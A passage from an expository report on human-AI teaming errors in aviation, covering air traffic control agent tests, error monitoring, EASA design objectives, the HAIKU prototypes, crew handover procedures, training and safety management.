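As a rule of thumb, after *n* runs without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the applicant would need about 300,000 runs without an error.

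One way to avoid this problem is to grade how the team works, since poor technique is more common than its worst results. A British project has graded the technique of air traffic control agents, but it did not test teamwork.

### The UK tests of air traffic control agents

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two software agents with practical examinations adapted from a NATS basic course for trainee controllers. NATS is the main British air traffic control provider. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for an efficient set of routes. From their descriptions, neither agent appears to rely on machine learning.

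Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and graded it. A certified assessor then decided whether the agent had met the standard in each area. The team tested both agents in January 2025 and a revised Hawk in August.

| Agent and test | Standard met | Standard not met |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
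| Hawk, January | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Grading technique can reveal errors that a count of separation losses would miss. According to the assessor's comments on both agents, the aircraft always kept the required distance apart. But NATS teaches controllers to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. By that standard, the comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

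Grades are useful only if different graders broadly agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement in ranking) to 1 (complete agreement). They graded the agents about as consistently as the trainees. Grading handovers or cross-checks in a human-AI team would require a similar test.

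The tests left out most of what a HAIRM measure would need. The course also covers communication and human factors, but the researchers excluded both from the assessment. The agents sent their instructions directly to the simulator, so no pilot could mishear them, and the researchers had fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. The people involved examined the agents rather than working with them. The results therefore describe only the agents' own errors, and an agent that passed in every area could still work badly with a controller.

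The same project has produced a third agent, Mallard, which simulates each plan before acting on it and can trace an instruction to the conflict that prompted it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mallard's behaviour matched expert reasoning in early walkthroughs with British controllers. That could help a controller understand the agent, but a walkthrough does not measure how often both would miss the same problem.

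### Looking for errors in service

Real operations provide far more flights to study than a simulator, but researchers don't know, as they would in a simulator, which advice was wrong or which events the system missed. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* calls monitoring especially important in a system's first six to twelve months.

Airlines already observe normal work through Line Operations Safety Audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on routine flights and records errors and how the crew deals with them. The airline agrees not to discipline anyone for what the observer sees. The observer could record that a pilot changed the allocation pattern without telling the other pilot, or approved a route without reading it. But crews may be more careful when observed, and an observer who doesn't know the current allocation pattern cannot tell whether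 a pilot has neglected a task or the task is assigned to the system.

Incident reports cover many more flights and can record what the crew believed, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported or how many handovers went well. A rise in reports after an airline introduces an assistant could mean more errors or just more interest in the assistant.

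The system can also record errors itself. The log of users' errors that EASA asks for under HF-28 should be kept after a shutdown, and the system should delete entries only at the operator's request. HF-34 refers to separate logs of system failures. A HAIRM error can be missing from both logs. For example, if nobody calls an ambulance because each party thinks the other will do it, the user has entered nothing wrong and the system has not failed.

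EASA's provision ORG-03 is broader. Under it, organisations should continuously assess safety using operational data and events in service, look for trends that might erode safety margins, and resolve the problems they find. EASA expects them to use "a set of safety-related metrics" but does not say which ones.

SafeTeam comes closer to naming measures, listing three indicators for an assistant that helps controllers with cruising traffic: the number of controller interventions, the time taken to resolve a conflict, and sector overload. The UK CAA encourages organisations to monitor such figures continuously and use them in safety reviews.

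None of the three measures is specific to HAIRM errors, and two are hard to interpret. Controllers may intervene less because the assistant has improved or because they have stopped checking it. Faster resolution of conflicts could reflect good teamwork or hasty approval. Overload is easier to interpret, but it is a condition that makes errors more likely, not an error. The figures would be more informative alongside a record of who checked what. SafeTeam's assistant was still at an early stage, and the project judged it premature to establish a regulatory position.

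### Corrections that leave no record

If a system loads the wrong route and the pilot notices and fixes it, there is no incident to report. The log may show only that the pilot edited the route, which pilots also do when they prefer a different one. The team's cross-check has worked, but the record makes it look as though the system made no error.

A hypothetical year of operations shows how misleading this can be. The system proposes 10,000 routes, and 40 of them are wrong. The pilots correct 38 of these, and the other two lead to incident reports. The pilots also reject 300 correct routes.

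| | Accepted | Rejected or corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routes | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Correct routes | 9,660 | 300 | 9,960 |

The system gets one route in 250 wrong, but the incident reports suggest only one in 5,000. If the airline relied on the reports and dropped the pilots' check, it could expect 40 wrong routes a year to get through instead of two.

Unreported corrections can also hide a decline in a model's reliability. SafeTeam notes that its air traffic control assistant had no mechanism for detecting drift, in which a model becomes less reliable as conditions move away from its training data. Controllers might compensate for months, which would increase their workload without changing the incident record.

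Research has paid less attention to such successes than to failures. Neogi and colleagues report that there is little data on how people keep operations safe. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. An audit that only checks whether pilots follow procedures would miss much of what they did.

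Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the advice they accept. In the invented year, the pilots accepted 96.6% of the routes, but that figure does not show whether they checked them. The airline could have experts review all 338 rejected routes. If the experts had the information the pilots had at the time, they would find the 38 silent corrections. With the full table, the airline could calculate the same rates as in a simulator. The commission rate would be 2 in 40, or 5%, and the rate of rejecting correct advice would be 3%.

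Errors that the pilots missed are harder to find if they lead to no incident. With two wrong routes among the 9,662 that the pilots accepted, a review of 500 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding neither.

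## How these errors can be reduced

A missed task often leaves no record, so airlines and manufacturers cannot wait for good error counts before acting. Manufacturers can change the system, and airlines and air traffic control providers can change their procedures, training and organisation. No published trial seems to have measured whether any of these changes lowers the rate of HAIRM errors, so the evidence comes from older automation, human teams and prototypes.

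### Changes to the system

The simplest change is a display that lists every task and who is assigned to it. In the diversion, it would show "call the controller: pilots" next to "fly the new route: system". It should also list the checks the pilots need to make on the system's work.

A display helps only if someone looks at it, and none of the Asiana 214 pilots noticed the mode change on theirs. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring that a task stay with its current holder until the other party accepts it. If a pilot asks the system to take over the radio and the system does not register the request, the pilot hears no acceptance and knows that the pilots are still responsible for the radio.

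The drawback is that pilots have more to acknowledge. A pilot who confirms dozens of handovers on every flight will probably start confirming them without reading, so it makes sense to require confirmation only where a missed task could do harm.

EASA has three objectives for errors that users make anyway. Suppose a pilot wants to divert to Shannon, whose four-letter code is EINN.

| Objective | What the system should do | Example |
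|---|---|---|
| HF-28 | Tolerate the error and keep working as intended | The pilot types "EIN". The system stays on the current route, explains that a letter is missing and asks for the code again. |
| HF-29 | Give the user a chance to detect the error | The pilot types "EIKN", the code for Knock. The system reads out "Knock" before it changes the route. |
| HF-30 | Inform the user efficiently once it has detected an error | The system finds that the chosen runway is too short. It warns the pilot by voice, because the pilot is looking outside. |

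The second example shows why a format check is not enough, because EIKN is a valid code. Under HF-29, EASA also wants the system to help with the correction. The system can suggest a value, but it should let the user enter the correction in a different way, confirm the new value and allow another attempt if that value is also wrong.

These objectives work better for wrong inputs than for HAIRM errors, many of which involve no input at all. The exception is EASA's alert for a missed change of radio frequency, which is triggered when an expected input is not made. Designers could extend this to other tasks. Before the aircraft leaves its cleared route, the system could check for a new clearance and alert the crew if there was none, whoever was responsible for getting it. This would catch the missing call to the controller, but not the missing ambulance if nobody had told the system to expect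 one.

Error tolerance can also hide a misunderstanding. If a pilot retunes a radio that the system controls and the system tunes it back without alerting the pilot, the flight continues safely, but the pilot is still wrong about who controls the radio. The message under HF-30 should therefore show who controls the radio as well as the correct frequency.

EASA's remedy for teamwork breakdown is less helpful because it points to HF-25, which covers modes of interaction. A designer who followed it literally might build a system that switches from voice to a display while the pilot is on the radio, which would be useful but would not restore a crew's trust after a series of false alarms. EASA probably meant HF-26, since other numbers are also off by one. The guidance under HF-25 is labelled HF-24, and a passage on training programmes cites ORG-06, which covers audits, instead of ORG-07.

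### The HAIKU requirements and trials

HAIKU, a European research project, tried to deal with such problems while AI assistants were still prototypes. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, of which the EU paid €5.8 million, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the project's entry in TRIMIS, an EU database of transport research.

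The project turned human factors research into questions for design teams. A team answers each question with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and gives its reasons. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* groups the questions into eight areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example of what the team has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether users take part in hazard analyses |
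| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Who controls the switch when a task changes hands |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether users can see the AI's representation of the situation |
| Communication | 21 | Whether users know the limits of the AI's language abilities |
| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people are present to recover if the AI fails |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Whether users have seen the AI give wrong advice in training |
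| Competencies and training | 18 | What new skills users need |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, user acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

The paper gives the total as 165 requirements, but its counts for the separate areas add up to 167. It also says that 51 of the requirements overlap with EASA's guidance. One teamworking question, very close to HF-27, is whether the design optimises "Human AI team resource management" and minimises errors in how the team functions. But a design team could answer "yes" without counting any errors.

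Between December 2023 and January 2025, the researchers went through the questions with the teams behind three prototypes, usually spending a full day on each. Each prototype also underwent a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) that included pilots or controllers who had used it in simulations.

| Prototype | What it does | Participants | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS (cockpit) | Helps a lone pilot recover from a startling event | 5 pilots in the first trial, 12 in the second | Pilots quickly regained situation awareness and control |
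| COMBI (cockpit) | Proposes up to three diversion airports to a two-pilot crew | 12 pilots | The calculation takes under a minute, against 12–15 minutes for a crew's own search |
| ISA (control tower) | Sets the order of landings and take-offs on a single runway | Tower controllers, number not given | Controllers found the early warning of traffic pressure useful |

A sudden event such as a lightning strike can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. The cockpit assistant FOCUS (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) detects this from signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires the pilot to look, and highlights the right instrument. It also varies the brightness of the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing. Five pilots tried FOCUS in two startling scenarios in an A320 simulator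 and welcomed it. The paper describes this evaluation as qualitative, so it is better evidence of what pilots liked than of how many errors the assistant prevented.

The requirements review raised 27 issues for the FOCUS team to consider, including how the pilot can tell whether the assistant is on, whether its highlights interfere with other alerts, and how the pilot can keep an overview of the emergency. Pilots had also found the red highlighting too strong. They had suggested adding a voice, which the team did.

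The on/off status matters for the division of work because FOCUS can start itself when the pilot is least able to notice. It could also start for the wrong reason. In *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), by members of the same team, the best method told startle from surprise with a mean accuracy of 85.7%, or about one error in seven. The pilot can switch FOCUS off at any time, which limits the harm if it starts wrongly.

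The **COMBI** assistant weighs factors such as fuel, runway length, ground-handling contracts and passengers' onward connections. The crew can ask for the reasons behind a proposal and change the priorities. The project team expects it to save crews at least ten minutes. However, the table compares the computer's calculation time with the crew's entire search, and the crew still needs time to check the proposals. A crew that has done the 15-minute search itself also knows why it ruled out the other airports.

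When an aircraft speeds up or slows down, ISA proposes a new runway sequence and, if the controller does nothing, applies it after a short time. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants in the first trial missed the arrows that mark a change. A controller who missed the arrows and did nothing could go on working from the old sequence while the system followed the new one. Larger arrows could prevent this error, and so could a rule that the controller must accept each change, so it would be both a design-related error and a HAIRM error.

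In all three sets of simulations, users noticed the AI's mistakes, which usually came from errors in its database. The project found that users did not trust the assistants too much. But they knew that they were using prototypes, nobody had taught them how to recognise faulty behaviour, and the trials were too short for reliance to build up. Many users warned that a single serious mistake would permanently destroy their trust.

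The design teams found the reviews useful and made changes because of them. But HAIKU did not compare reviewed designs with unreviewed ones, and the published results give no rates of HAIRM error. The teams also could not answer many of the questions on training and organisation so early in development.

Kirwan and colleagues examined what happens if ISA changes the sequence just as one controller takes over from another. The new controller has to understand the traffic at once and may not know what the assistant has just changed. The researchers concluded that the handover checklist needs a short briefing on ISA.

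### Procedures for a mixed crew

An airline or control centre can add a briefing like that without waiting for new software. Finding the existing routines that depend on a second person is harder.

When the pilot flying sets a new altitude, a callout prompts the pilot monitoring to check it. If the system sets the altitude instead, that callout disappears unless someone designs a replacement. In a revised routine, the system would announce the altitude, and the pilot monitoring would compare it with the clearance and say "checked".

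Checklists need a similar review. Items assigned to "the crew" should instead name a specific person or the system. The party that did the work should not be the only one to confirm it, because a system that calculates the landing distance and then ticks "landing distance calculated" has not checked its calculation.

The crew and the system also need rules for who acts when, and these work best if they depend on something both can observe. For instance, the system might propose a new route if a storm comes within 20 nautical miles. If the pilots do not answer within 30 seconds, it repeats the proposal by voice and stays on the current route. If they still do not respond, it follows the procedure for possible incapacitation. A rule like this stops the system from treating silence as approval, while still letting it respond if the crew is unconscious.

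This is how a procedure for handing over the diversion might look:

1. The pilot flying names the tasks to hand over instead of a goal: choose an airport, call the controller, load the route and fly it.
2. The system reads the tasks back and displays the full list, including those that stay with the pilots.
3. The pilot monitoring compares the list with what the flight needs and names anything missing, such as an ambulance. The pilot flying assigns it.
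4. The pilot flying says "confirmed". Until then, every task stays with its previous holder.
5. The system announces that it has its tasks. It does not leave the cleared route until it has a new clearance.
6. The pilot monitoring checks the route against the clearance and the fuel against the gauges, and says aloud that each check is complete.
7. The pilots go through the list again before the approach, and whenever the destination or the passenger's condition changes.
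8. Either pilot can take back a task by naming it. The system then reports what it has done and what remains.

In the diversion that went wrong, step 1 would have made the call to the controller explicit, and step 5 would have stopped the turn. Step 3 gives the crew a chance to think of something the designers did not list.

Nobody has tested this procedure, but there is some evidence from hospitals for structured handovers between people. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reports that medical errors fell by 23% in nine hospitals after doctors adopted a standard way of handing over patients. The study compared errors before and after the change, and the programme included training, so the procedure alone may not explain the improvement.

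A small request, such as asking the system to check the weather, needs only a readback, not all eight steps. Crews also leave out steps when they are busy, as the pilot flying Asiana 214 did with a required callout. Reminders are less effective than assigned actions. In Skitka's experiments, adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no difference, so step 6 specifies the person, the two things to compare and the words that complete the check.

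### What training would have to add

Ordinary CRM courses teach pilots to question a colleague. Pollitt and colleagues argue that courses will also have to teach crews to challenge, verify and manage an AI's output. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, propose training scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Pilots would practise saying that they are unsure and describing how the AI's output differs from what they expected. Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*, list behaviours that an instructor could observe, such as clearly stating disagreement with the AI and intervening in time.

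For HAIRM errors, the training should also cover how work is divided. In one session, the assistant could recommend an airport based on an old weather report. The instructor would grade the crew's choice of airport and how the crew worked, including whether the pilots knew whose job it was to check the report's age, whether either of them said that something looked wrong, and whether they took the task back or both started doing it. In another session, the assistant could fail halfway through a handover.

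Such practice need not be expensive. Pollitt and colleagues cite research suggesting that simple simulations, if carefully designed, can teach coordination at least as well as realistic ones. Airline crews could probably rehearse handovers on a desktop computer before using a full simulator.

EASA asks organisations to adapt their training to AI by identifying the competencies people need and changing the syllabus to match (ORG-07). ORG-08 extends this to users' licences and certificates. EASA also wants awareness training for everyone up to top management, and for instructors, examiners and inspectors. The listed topics include the basics of AI, the AI levels, human factors, ethics and security. The division of tasks is not listed, though it would fit under human factors.

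The applicant must also identify new competencies and possible gaps in training (ET-07) and assess whether users could lose skills (ET-08). This analysis will help crews only if it reaches the people who write the airline's syllabus.

The evidence that training changes behaviour is fairly good. It includes the CRM reviews, which drew on trainees' own reports, and simulator studies of a narrower skill, coping with startle. In an experiment published by EASA, forty volunteer airline pilots learned a technique for managing startle and applied it effectively in the simulator. In another study, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, trained crews performed equally well in both test scenarios. Its researcher, Gillen, wanted further work on whether the effect lasts.

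The CRM reviews could not show that training makes operations safer. Some evidence comes from surgery, where Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training based on CRM with 34 that had not yet done so. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in the hospitals with training and by 7% in the others. The researchers did not assign the hospitals at random, and all the teams were human.

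None of these studies tested crews that share tasks with an AI. The closest evidence is less encouraging, since training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission among Skitka's students, and many HAIRM errors are omissions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* cites research showing that complacency affects both new and experienced users and is hard to train away.

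Good training material may also be taught poorly. Pollitt and colleagues report complaints that CRM has often become a "checkbox" exercise, taught through lectures or e-learning with little practice. Regulators have tended to add topics after accidents without restructuring the syllabus, and their guidance lists topics without prescribing the content. Working with AI could easily become another briefly covered topic in a crowded course.

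### What the organisation can do

Airlines already have safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. *The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) proposes adding hazards specific to AI, including unclear decision authority, which the airline would address by clarifying its policy. The paper is conceptual and does not test the proposal. The proposal could help reduce HAIRM errors by making a named manager responsible for how work is divided between people and the AI after the system enters service. If a software update lets the assistant answer air traffic controllers, that manager would have to determine which procedures, checks and training the change affects.

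The manager will need crews to report problems, including those that did no harm. European law already protects much of this reporting under the principle of just culture, which means that organisations learn from honest mistakes instead of punishing them. EASA also wants users and others outside the organisation to have a way to report risks or bias in an AI-based system (ORG-05).

AI could make people more reluctant to report errors. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a pilot may have to explain to a court why they followed bad AI advice without recognising it, or why they rejected the AI's advice and then had an accident. An airline can promise not to punish the pilot in either case, but it cannot promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges.

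Fear of blame may also affect decisions during the work. Sarikaya and colleagues interviewed staff at Turkish Airlines, which uses AI in areas such as flight planning and crew scheduling. The interviews suggested that people may be less willing to challenge the AI when it is unclear who is accountable for a decision, particularly in hierarchical settings. Two of the three authors work for the airline, and the study does not measure how often this happens. Still, the finding gives airlines a reason to decide who is accountable before a dispute arises.

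Staffing limits what all the other remedies can achieve. In an invented example, a tower has two controllers who can each handle 20 aircraft an hour without an AI assistant and 30 with one. If the airport expects 30 aircraft an hour, it may decide that one controller is enough. If the assistant then fails, that controller has ten aircraft an hour too many and nobody to help. Two controllers could still handle 40. HAIKU's question about having enough skilled people to recover from a failure addresses this risk. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the EU's list of the project's outputs, also includes guidance on future workforce requirements.

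### Would a better allocation make the rest unnecessary?

Relying on procedures and training has a drawback, because each new callout or course gives crews more to remember, often to make up for a designer's poor division of work between crew and system. If pilots keep forgetting a callout that the system could make, the manufacturer should assign it to the system. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes training people to operate a poorly designed system as a poor strategy. An Asiana instructor's warnings about the autothrottle, for example, did not prevent the crash at San Francisco.

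Task allocation may also be improved during the work. The European project CODA tested a system that predicts air traffic controllers' mental state and adapts the automation to it. The Technical University of Madrid (UPM) reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and positive feedback from controllers on task allocation. However, the system has reached only the second of nine technology readiness levels, and these results do not include error rates. The system would also create more handovers, which need their own procedures.

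The usual reply is that no allocation of tasks covers every situation. The crew of Qantas 32 had to take back a task from a monitoring system that could not assess so many failures at once. Reallocation also does not remove all the burden, because a pilot who is still accountable for calling the controller has to check that the system made the call.

A procedure for one specific event has the same weakness as an allocation, since someone had to foresee the event. The handover procedure above is more general because it works for any task the crew can name. Training is the main remedy for situations nobody foresaw, provided the training scenarios vary. According to Pollitt and colleagues, fixed and predictable scenarios mostly teach compliance, while varied ones lead to better performance in unexpected events.

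An invented example shows how the remedies could combine. Suppose an airline's crews miss 100 tasks a year, 80 of them in situations that the designers could have foreseen. If the manufacturer allocated tasks better and prevented nine-tenths of those 80, 28 missed tasks would remain. Training that prevents a quarter of all missed tasks would leave 75 on its own, or 21 if it followed the reallocation. The reallocation would prevent more missed tasks than the training, but it could not have prevented 20 of the 28 that remain.

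The objection is therefore right about recurring errors. If several crews miss the same task in similar circumstances, the manufacturer or the airline should reassign it before asking crews to be more careful. Crews may still need a new procedure in the meantime, because a software change takes longer, as it did for the 737 MAX. An airline that relies on a temporary procedure should set a date for replacing it and decide in advance what to do if the new software is late.
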